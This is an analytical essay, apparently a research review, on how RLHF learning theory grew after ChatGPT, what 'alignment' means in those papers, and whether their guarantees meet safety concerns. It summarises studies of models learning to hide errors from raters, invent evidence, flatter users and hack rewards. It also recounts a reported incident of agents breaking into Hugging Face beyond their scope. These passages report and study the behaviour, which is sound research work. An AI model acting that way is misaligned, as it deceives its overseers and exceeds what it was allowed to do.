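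Workshops are weaker evidence than papers because a few enthusiasts can organize several. The six organizers of the first COLT workshop included Dylan Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy, who had co-written the XPO paper, and Audrey Huang, who was first author on the χPO paper.

### What was in place before ChatGPT

| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| Theory paper on learning human goals that cites AI safety as a motive | 2017 |
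| Language models trained with a reward model and a KL penalty | 2019 |
| First guarantees for comparisons of whole trajectories | 2019–2020 |
| Main results on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning | 2020–2022 |
| OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT | March 2022 |
| $16.6 million in alignment grants, many to academics | April 2022 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 |
| Zhu and colleagues' analysis | January 2023 |

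These dates are hard to explain without ChatGPT, because everything else on the list came earlier. But some of those items came only shortly before, and papers take time to write, so those items may also help explain the dates.

### The tools already fitted

Theorists reused existing proofs, and the people who had developed the existing tools were among the first to take up the problem, as we would expect if familiar tools were the main attraction. Wang and colleagues concluded that "preference feedback is not difficult to address given the existing knowledge" of ordinary reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning theory already offered solutions to the exploration problem "at a conceptual level". The strongest of these solutions were too slow to compute in general, so Xie and colleagues looked for features of language models that would make them practical.

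Yue and Joachims, who had posed the dueling bandit problem in 2009, both spoke at the 2023 ICML workshop. Joachims's talk, *Learning from Pairwise Preferences* (2023), had the subtitle "From Search Rankings to ChatBots". Aadirupa Saha, a co-author of *Dueling RL*, was one of the organizers. The organizers pointed out in the workshop's *CALL FOR PAPER* (2023) that the core ideas had been "percolating through our communities for a long time".

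The main objection to this explanation is that if the ideas had been around for so long, the fit cannot explain why the surge began in 2023. The objection is weaker for fixed datasets, because theorists had only recently worked out pessimism for offline reinforcement learning. All eight works that Zhu and colleagues cite on it came out between 2020 and 2022, so ChatGPT's release has to explain a delay of perhaps two years in this branch of the theory.

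Good mathematical tools were not enough to attract many theorists to some other alignment problems. Debate could be analyzed with complexity theory in 2018, and Amin, Jiang and Singh used standard geometric methods to learn a person's hidden reward in 2017, but neither led to a comparable surge of research.

Two tutorials from 2026 try to recruit researchers from other fields by showing how the problem fits their existing work. Liu, Shi and Sun offer "a bridge for statisticians entering LLM alignment", describing a prompt as a covariate, the reward as a latent score, and the KL penalty as a form of regularization. Their proposed agenda consists of subjects statisticians already work on, such as experimental design and uncertainty quantification. Zeng and colleagues make a similar case to signal-processing researchers, comparing the recovery of preferences from choices to the reconstruction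 of a signal from measurements. Both tutorials appeared more than three years after the first analysis, so they are better evidence of how the field keeps growing than of why it started.

### A famous system made the problem important

If this explanation is right, work should have started soon after ChatGPT's release, and papers should mention the system. Zhu and colleagues name ChatGPT on their first page and credit RLHF with several of ChatGPT's skills, including admitting mistakes and rejecting inappropriate requests. They also say that their analysis "justifies the empirical success of RLHF in InstructGPT and ChatGPT". The organizers of the ICML workshop called language models a success story that had shown the "dormant potential" of preference feedback. The outline of the NeurIPS tutorial, *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences*, lists voting theory, recommender systems and ChatGPT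 as motivating examples.

Zhu and colleagues may well have begun their work before ChatGPT came out. Their paper appeared two months afterward, which is a short time in which to choose a problem, prove several theorems and run simulations, and the system they analyze in detail is InstructGPT, which OpenAI had described the previous March. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had already published their work on general preferences in 2022. The theory would therefore probably have grown somewhat without ChatGPT, though it is hard to believe that it would have grown as fast.

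Fame also doesn't explain why theorists chose comparisons in particular. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts about 1,296 papers on large language models in 2025, up from almost none and more than any other topic had in any year. RLHF theory might simply have grown as part of this general move towards language models. Within that move, comparisons were unusually convenient because theorists could easily turn them into a bandit problem.

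### The problem came with data and a clear objective

RLHF gave theorists a loss function to analyze and a natural measure of success, the true reward of the final policy. By contrast, researchers on logical uncertainty had to invent a criterion for good reasoning before they could prove that anything met it. This difference probably made RLHF easier for theorists to take up, but it can't explain why they did so after ChatGPT rather than earlier. According to Lambert, a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models had already established many of the terms in use today, including reward models and KL distances. Over the next three years, researchers applied the method to summarization, question answering with a web browser, and dialogue.

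Access to data seems to have mattered little at first. Zhu and colleagues tested their theorems on simulated comparisons, which anyone could have generated in 2019. Real data from the leading companies were also hard to get. Around the time of ICML 2023, Lambert wrote in *Specifying objectives in RLHF* that many people were obviously getting value from the method, and listed "research embargoes" among the limits on scientific understanding of it. Public models and preference data became more important when theorists began to propose algorithms such as XPO, because reviewers and users would want to see these algorithms work on a language model.

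### Companies and funders

Author affiliations on five works suggest that university researchers started the theory and companies joined when it led to algorithms worth testing, though five works are too few to describe the whole literature. Two of the earliest papers came entirely from universities, one by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao at Berkeley and the other by Wang, Liu and Jin at Princeton. Those two papers, the XPO paper and the two tutorials from 2026 have 24 authors between them, of whom five worked at a company. Four were at Microsoft and worked on XPO, and the fifth, at Google DeepMind, is one of the signal-processing tutorial's nine authors.

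Much of industry's influence can go unrecorded in affiliations. A student may have a company internship or pick a topic that will help them find a job. Lambert described RLHF in 2023 as part of machine learning's change "from a research practice to a revenue driver", and students will have noticed that too. How much this affected theorists' choices is guesswork.

People worried about AI risk were already funding research before ChatGPT. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16.6 million in grants in April 2022. One of the research directions was "Techniques for enhancing human feedback", and the recipients Open Philanthropy named for it included the language researchers Yoav Artzi, Samuel Bowman and Greg Durrett. The grants could have helped build interest in human feedback, but no visible wave of theory followed in the seven months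 before ChatGPT's release.

### Concern about AI risk

Many of these papers use the language of safety. Zhu and colleagues begin with "the alignment problem", and Noam Razin, who studies how RLHF and DPO fail, opens the abstract of *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment* with the need for "safe and helpful language models". Zeng and colleagues hope their tutorial will lead to innovation in AI safety.

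The specific reasons authors give are mostly practical. Wang and colleagues start from the difficulty of writing a good reward function by hand. Xie and colleagues want to use fewer human judgments, and they hope exploration will produce "novel, potentially super-human capabilities". Someone whose main concern was losing control of AI would probably see such capabilities as a reason for caution. But authors write introductions partly to persuade reviewers, so some of these theorists may be more worried than their papers suggest.

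One longtime AI safety researcher's recollections suggest that most of the field took up alignment for practical reasons. The researcher remembers professors telling students that alignment was a waste of time. That changed from about 2020, because models such as GPT-3 could do many useful things but it took skill to get them to do so. By this account, most researchers who then took up alignment saw it as a real technical problem and did not expect it to lead to human extinction. But the same researcher noticed established professors becoming seriously worried about extinction in 2021, and more so in 2022, so fear of AI was rising just before the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT and could have contributed to it. These recollections concern AI researchers in general, and theorists may have differed.

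The choice of problem is a stronger objection to the idea that catastrophic risk was theorists' main motive. Theorists with that motive could have worked on irreversible mistakes, as Cohen and Hutter did in 2020, or on how to supervise systems more capable than their judges. Far more theorists studied how well a model learns from ordinary raters.

### How the explanations fit together

In 2018, theorists had suitable tools for studying debate and a safety motive to do so, but no widely used product depended on it. Between 2019 and 2022, they had suitable tools for studying RLHF, which also had a clear objective and working systems, though these were little known outside research. Few theorists worked on either. After ChatGPT, RLHF had all these advantages and was also famous, and many theorists worked on it. This pattern suggests that fame explains most of the timing, and that the fit with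 existing tools explains why theorists chose preference comparisons over the many other problems raised by language models.

Three cases aren't enough to settle the question, because offline theory matured and attitudes to risk changed at about the same time. It would help to have a case where someone offered theorists money and well-defined problems but there was no famous product.

### The UK's attempt to recruit theorists

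In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project breaks large arguments for the safety of an AI system into smaller problems that belong to existing fields, then pays experts in those fields to work on them. Geoffrey Irving, who works at the institute and co-invented the AI safety method called debate, advertised the programme to users of the proof checker Lean in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025). He wrote that a core theme was to increase the number of experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory who work on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before".

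The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda has four parts:

- **Training dynamics** asks whether a few measurable quantities can predict what a network will become, early enough to intervene.
- **Generalisation** asks which of the many functions that fit the training data a network will learn, and whether it could behave well in training and pursue harmful goals afterwards.
- **Scalable oversight and preference learning** asks how to reward good behaviour that people can't judge reliably.
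- **Worst-case robustness** asks how to limit rare failures, including those that an attacker causes deliberately.

In the agenda's part on preference learning, the institute notes that online training gives only an average guarantee, so individual errors can still occur, and a capable model might be able to choose where they fall. The institute also asks whether a model could decline unsafe questions while its regret stays bounded, and whether one can put an upper limit on how fast further training erodes safety constraints. Another problem, which builds on Kosoy's programme, is to find learning guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models. None of the listed problems concerns how many comparisons a reward model needs.

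The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. Total funding had by then reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, so companies that build AI systems now pay for some of the theory about them.

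Some of the money went to people whose work RLHF theorists already used. Benjamin Van Roy, who introduced the eluder dimension with Daniel Russo, is working on a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses catastrophic risk. He is also part of a project led by the statistician John Duchi on the data that agents need to reflect honest human preferences, as Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced $165,000 each for Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang. Kong will test whether a statistical approach to online fine-tuning can correct misaligned behaviour that models learn over time, and Jiang will estimate the frequency of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

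Other grants went outside learning theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives and information in AI systems, and a team at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen is studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The grant announcement lists learning theory among the funded fields but does not give the number of projects, out of 60, that belong to it. Not all the recipients were new to the subject. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for example, had already received one of the 2022 alignment grants.

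Theorists on the fund's advisory board give reasons more closely tied to safety than those in most RLHF papers. On the UK AI Security Institute's website for the fund, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says such guarantees are fundamental because AI is an attractive target for attackers. These are endorsements on a promotional page from people who had already agreed to help, so they don't show what motivates theorists in general.

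The number of applications suggests that money and well-defined problems can attract researchers without a famous product, but not that the researchers will stay. Amii's grants last one year with an option for a second, and the Tübingen team has funding for two years. The institute says on *The Alignment Project* website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

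## What does "alignment" mean in these papers?

Theorists use "alignment" to mean at least four things: a goal, a property of an AI system, a stage of training, and an optimization problem. Early writers on AI risk mostly meant the goal or the property. Nearly all the theorems about learning from comparisons concern the optimization problem, even in papers that begin with human values.

### Definitions from 2014 to 2021

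*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI published the report in December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The report sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its programmers give it, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent cooperates when the programmers correct their mistakes.

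Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the CIRL paper, wanted proofs of alignment. The interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) described his aim as AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. In his slides, Russell proposes that a machine learn people's values by observing them. He calls this "probably approximately aligned learning", a play on "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard kind of guarantee in learning theory. A proof that an estimated reward is probably close to the true one is therefore roughly the kind of result Russell had in mind.

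Other early writers applied the word to the objective instead of the machine. According to a grant abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, better decision-making may lead to worse outcomes "when the objective is misaligned". At MIRI, Taylor et al. (2016) divided the work into trying to specify the right objective and designing systems that do little damage when the objective is somewhat wrong.

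Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate paper, proposed a narrower meaning in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He defined an AI as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an AI that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody knows how to apply words like "trying" to a machine. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same property.

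### From human values to a formula

Researchers in language processing used "alignment" to mean matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, for example from Chinese to English. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this older, unrelated meaning, but uses the word to mean making a model's outputs fit human expectations. It treats this as a separate phase after pretraining.

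The InstructGPT paper helped bring about this change. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, quote that paper's statement that models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful outputs "are not aligned with their users". They call this view "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", because under it a model is aligned if its observable behaviour is what users or developers want. They report that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on preventing an AI takeover.

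Theorists then had to express alignment mathematically. Zhu and colleagues begin by saying that the alignment problem "aims at aligning human values with machine learning systems". On the next page, they model human values as a linear "ground-truth reward provided by a human", and their theorems concern how well one can learn it. A footnote says that they hold the reward's features fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis".

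Huang and colleagues also narrow the meaning of alignment in stages. In their introduction, they describe RLHF as a tool "to align these models to human values". In the next section, they adopt "a contextual bandit formulation of the alignment problem" and then define offline alignment as using a fixed set of comparisons to find a policy with high true reward.

Gölz and colleagues are more explicit about what they leave out. They ask whether training gives users high average utility, but call this only "a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment". They also study a single prompt, "for theoretical tractability". Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) say in *Human-AI Alignment*, a NeurIPS tutorial, that most alignment work assumes there is one set of values to align with. Gölz and colleagues drop this assumption by allowing users to differ.

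Some papers define alignment with almost no reference to human values. According to the abstract of *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), the goal of alignment is to change a model's distribution to get "a higher expected reward while keeping φ close to p", where p is the original model and φ the new one. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), an "aligned LM" is a probability distribution that maximizes expected reward within a limit on the KL divergence.

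The table gives an example of each sense.

| Sense | Example | Source | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "steering learning algorithms towards the goals and interests of humans" | Zhu and colleagues | AI works against people's interests |
| Property of a system | "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do" | AXRP | The AI is trying to do something else |
| Training stage | "the next step is called alignment or fine-tuning" | Zeng and colleagues | The developer leaves the stage out or does it badly |
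| Optimization problem | "a higher expected reward while keeping φ close to p" | *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* | The policy scores below the optimum |

The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues contains all four. They first define alignment loosely, as a guarantee that a system produces what the user intends, without side effects or behaviours "such as deception or manipulation". "More technically", it involves "fine-tuning or adjusting a base model". A few pages later they describe it as the step after pretraining, and then a boxed problem statement gives the goal as training a model whose outputs fit "human values, ethical principles, and intended use cases". In their discussion of algorithms, the problem is to fit and maximize a reward. Their example of preference data is a student's email to a professor about a late assignment, where the better answer is the more polite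 one. Deception and manipulation are much harder to capture in such data than politeness, because a rater has to notice them first.

### Where the senses come apart

Christiano's example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose oranges have a true reward of 1 and apples 0. The well-meaning AI that buys apples is aligned in Christiano's sense, but its suboptimality is 1, the worst possible. Suboptimality is 0 for a misaligned AI that buys oranges only to keep its operator's trust until it can do as it likes. Christiano also warned against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans aren't trying to maximize it.

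The optimization problem also places no condition on the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) begins with models whose output may be "toxic, deceiving, or otherwise harmful". It then calls maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty "the alignment problem", and the solution "the aligned model". Suppose the reward is 1 for an insult and 0 for anything else, and that π_ref insults the user once in 100 responses. With β = 0.1, the "aligned model" insults the user 99.6% of the time. The paper's main theorem covers this reward too, so the gain in expected reward is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences from π_ref to the new model and back.

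Using "alignment" to mean a training stage leads to sentences that would make little sense under the older definitions, which treat it as a property. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why "aggressive alignment" with a faulty reward leads to reward hacking, and Huang and colleagues describe a model whose quality "degrades over the course of the alignment process". Under the older definitions, a process that makes a model worse for people is not aligning it.

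The same gap appeared in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and the evaluator METR called it a "misalignment incident". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent as saying that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it. This is clearly misalignment in Christiano's sense, but we can't say whether it is in the optimization sense until we know what reward the agents were trained on and how well they scored on it.

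### Criticism of the word

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term from political theory for a word that unites people because it has no fixed meaning. Kirk and colleagues found writers who wanted to align AI with standards, wants, motives, several kinds of preferences, intents, expectations and goals. Nearly everyone can support alignment in the abstract, but training a model requires data, and somebody has to decide what the raters should judge and how. They argue that choosing the values to align a model with then becomes a matter of choosing whose values to use.

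They recommend that researchers state whether raters judge which answer is better overall or judge a specific quality, such as honesty, and whether raters must use one definition or can apply their own. Disagreement is error if all raters must use the same definition, but it may be what the researchers want to measure if raters apply their own. The Bradley–Terry model is better suited to datasets with one imposed definition, although theorists rarely say which kind they have in mind.

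Jha and colleagues argue more strongly that the different meanings call for conflicting work. They distinguish between performing tasks reliably, having good effects on society, and avoiding an AI takeover. Training a model to make fewer things up helps with the first two. But someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable, and so better at scheming if its aims are bad. Training a model to make its written reasoning look inoffensive could also teach it to hide its intentions. They ask researchers to say what they are aligning and with what, and to use qualified terms such as "preference alignment" for the stand-ins they measure.

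In a 2022 post, Christiano argued that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that if companies used it to make models "extremely conservative and inoffensive", people who disliked those models might turn against alignment research as a whole. Stephen Casper replied that he shared this worry but disagreed that work on existential safety is separate from near-term work.

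### The case for a narrow definition

A theorem needs an exact definition of success, such as "come within ε of the best expected reward." "Act in accordance with human values" isn't exact enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could calculate a limit that applies to every training algorithm only because they had first defined the problem exactly.

Some people who used "alignment" in its broad sense wanted this kind of precision. Soares and Fallenstein argued that confidence in an advanced system requires knowing "precisely what problem the system is intended to solve". They compared this to chess, where programmers needed a formal account of the game as a tree of moves before they could justify any practical shortcut. But they also gave an example of a formalization that leaves out something essential. If we score agents by a reward computed from what they observe, the highest-scoring agents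 may be those that seize control of their own observations.

Großmann's criticism of the broad sense also supports the defence. If people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can apply the label to almost any failure afterwards. If an AI system had invented the transformer architecture in 2000, we might have called it aligned then and misaligned later if transformers caused great harm. Großmann therefore wants researchers to specify the target in advance, which the theory papers do. He concedes that developers can achieve "narrow, well-specified objectives" under restricted conditions.

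Technical terms often have narrower meanings than the same words in everyday use. "Regret" in bandit theory has nothing to do with remorse, and readers soon learn this. "Alignment" is more likely to confuse them, because many papers on alignment open with human values or harmful behaviour, while papers on regret don't open with remorse.

### Has the change misled anyone?

This use of "alignment" has probably misled few specialists. Zhu et al. and Huang et al. define their problems in full before formally stating their main theorems, so anyone who reads that far knows what they have proved.

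The risk is greater for people who read only titles and abstracts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that solves "the alignment problem" exactly, while Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable. Both can be right, because the formula assumes a known reward, whereas Großmann is writing about guarantees for complex systems in open-ended use.

Writers can slip between senses of "alignment". Großmann, for example, partly bases his claim that alignment is not well defined on *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. He accurately describes the paper's result as a failure of standard methods for combining preferences. But a suitable voting rule avoids that failure, so the result is weak evidence that human values can't define a target.

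Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that win rates can be a poor measure of "true alignment", because an answer that begins with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions may beat one that gives them directly. They prefer a reward whose absolute size means something. That works if the reward comes from written criteria, which they mention, but we can't tell from a reward model trained only on comparisons whether the better of two answers is safe. This doesn't affect their theorem, which concerns only the gain in reward.

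Jha and colleagues' policy example is the EU AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the meanings they describe. They fear that an auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the concern was whether it can copy itself, or the reverse. This is plausible, but they don't report a case of it. They acknowledge the objection that their argument rests on no surveys or counts, and reply that researchers must clarify the concepts before they can measure anything.

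The evidence so far therefore points to some loose arguments and a real risk of confusion outside the field, but no documented harm. Theorists could easily reduce that risk by writing "KL-penalized reward maximization" or "preference alignment" in their titles and abstracts when that is what they mean.

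## Do the results address the concerns of AI safety?

A theorem about preference data can be useful for safety even if it relies on a narrow definition of "alignment". The results deal well with the concern that a developer has too few comparisons. Most other safety concerns involve either a violation of an assumption that the theorems need or something that suboptimality doesn't measure.

### The chain of assumptions

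The usual guarantee has three main assumptions: raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the class of reward functions contains the true reward, and the comparisons cover the best policy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that also protects raters' privacy. Without the privacy protection, with probability at least 1 − δ, a pessimistic learner with n comparisons falls short of the best penalized score, on average over prompts, by at most about C·e^R·log(N/δ)/(βn), where C is a coverage coefficient and N is the effective size of the reward class.

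If the assumptions hold, doubling the data halves the bound on statistical error, so developers can solve this problem by paying for more comparisons.

The guarantee also holds under some kinds of rater error. In the private version of the theorem, a program flips each answer at random with a known probability f before the developer sees it, so nobody can be sure what any one rater said. The n comparisons are then worth only as much as (1 − 2f)²·n unflipped ones. Flipping a quarter of the answers means collecting four times as many, and flipping 45% means collecting a hundred times as many. The same calculation applies to raters who press the wrong button at random at a known rate. Random errors like these only increase the amount of data needed, but errors that all lean the same way change the reward that the learner converges to.

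### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who can't see everything an AI system did. These raters form beliefs about what happened and prefer whichever result has the higher expected reward under those beliefs. However many comparisons it has, RLHF then learns how good each result looks to them rather than how good it is.

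In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. It can do this with normal logging, which reports any error, or add a command that suppresses errors. The rater reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried.

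| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors, even though a hidden failure has a lower total value (−5) than a visible one (−4). The rater values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −2, halfway between the values of a hidden failure and of never having tried. The agent returns to normal logging only if the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

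Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose that installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values this at −4.4. An agent trained with RLHF instead tries to install CUDA with normal logging, which is worth −2.5, because the rater then has no reason to suspect a hidden failure.

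Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, they prove that if RLHF ranks a worse policy above the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of the two behaviours. This follows from how they define the terms. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the amount by which raters overestimate it on average, minus the amount by which they underestimate it. If a worse policy looks better than the best one, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best one. The same problem affects DPO.

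The usual guarantees still hold in this example, but they apply to the apparent reward. With more comparisons, RLHF becomes more certain to choose the policy that hides errors.

A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could instead fit a reward to what actually happened. Lang and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Any two reward functions that lead to the same choices must differ only by a constant. The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition, because a successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression. Suppose the rater thinks the two equally likely and values the log at 11. The rater would make the same choices if ordinary success were worth 1 and success with errors suppressed were worth 21, which also average 11. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors.

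Lang and colleagues also compared ordinary RLHF with a learner that knew the rater's beliefs, in four tests with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The other learner found it in three of the four tests, though they put one of these down to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the beliefs lead only to small errors in the reward. The hard part is finding out what raters believe about thousands of lines of log that they haven't read.

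### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators, who were paid more for correct decisions, then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

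| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions | Human judgments on similar questions | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were correct only slightly more often. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF, and they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 41.0% before. The question-answering models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write.

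Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in deployed models, which are much larger and whose raters may have more time. In the programming task, the reward came from the two simplest tests rather than from a reward model trained on human judgments. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because they imitate human judgment fairly well. The tests' correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators.

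Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training magnifies this preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that endorses it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the endorsing answer's reward is 0.405 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 58. A model that endorsed 10% of false beliefs before training would endorse about 86% of them afterwards.

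When rewards vary within each group of answers, endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among endorsing answers than among correcting ones. With a large β, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. With a small β, the highest rewards dominate the averages, so a few very popular endorsing answers can make endorsement more common even if raters usually prefer corrections.

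To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues collected many prompts containing a mistake. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

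Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy, a penalty on the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop the share of such answers from rising. In the example with a 60% preference, the penalty would be 0.405. Of all the policies that don't increase endorsement, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that RLHF would have produced without it. But to apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that reliably detects when an answer endorses a false belief, and detection is hard when the belief is only implied. They haven't tested the remedy on a language model.

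However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

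These results don't contradict the theorem, because preference training should increase endorsement on some prompts and reduce it on others. They also don't cleanly test bias in human raters, because one of the three models, Olmo 3, learned from pairs that no rater had compared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters in three preference datasets favoured agreement only slightly on average, and often most strongly where agreeing was appropriate. Human feedback can teach models to flatter on particular kinds of prompts, but the popular claim that it does so in general is too strong.

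### Small reward errors that allow bad policies

Even with unbiased raters, a small average error in the fitted reward can allow a large loss when coverage is poor, as the analysis of χPO showed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that no method can always avoid this. Let e be the reward model's typical error on responses drawn from π_ref, measured as a root mean square. Take any method of choosing a response and any achievable coverage level C of at least 16. There is then a problem on which the method earns at least

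√C·e/4

less than some policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C. For C = 10,000 and e = 0.01, the loss is at least 0.25. The typical error can be that small because it averages over all responses. A reward model that is wrong by 1 about one response in 10,000, and exactly right about the rest, has e = 0.01.

This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often real reward models have such errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) constructs cases in which the reward is wrong about only three of the moves available to an agent. The best policies for these faulty rewards were between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return, well below the reference policy at the 40th.

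The KL penalty can fail even more completely when the errors have heavy tails, so that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reward model overestimates a response by more than t with probability 1/t². The chance of an overestimate above a million is then one in a trillion, and a policy could raise it to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average learned reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 and true quality hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy tails the learned reward can grow without limit in this way while the KL divergence approaches zero.

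The other theorems exclude this case by assuming a bounded reward, and developers could also impose a bound. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. But they think real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Their result on heavy-tailed errors is more useful as a warning about future sources of reward than as an explanation of present failures.

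*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve the policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if the more accurate model gives similar scores to most of the responses the policy currently produces.

Researchers have also tried to make training robust to a faulty reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when the learned reward correlates with the true one on a base policy's behaviour, but optimizing it produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every true reward with a given correlation to the learned one and optimizes for the worst of them. The score is a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy, so a policy with a positive score can't be worse than the base policy.

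This works only if the developer knows a safe value for the correlation. The developer could estimate it by having experts carefully check a sample of answers. If the experts also mistake convincing answers for correct ones, the estimate will be too high and the guarantee won't hold.

### Rare disasters

A policy with a suboptimality of 0.01 may fail completely on one prompt in a hundred. If it answers a million prompts a day, it could give 10,000 of the worst possible answers. To be sure of no more than one such answer a day, the developer needs a suboptimality of one in a million. The number of comparisons needed usually grows as 1/ε², so this takes 100 million times as many.

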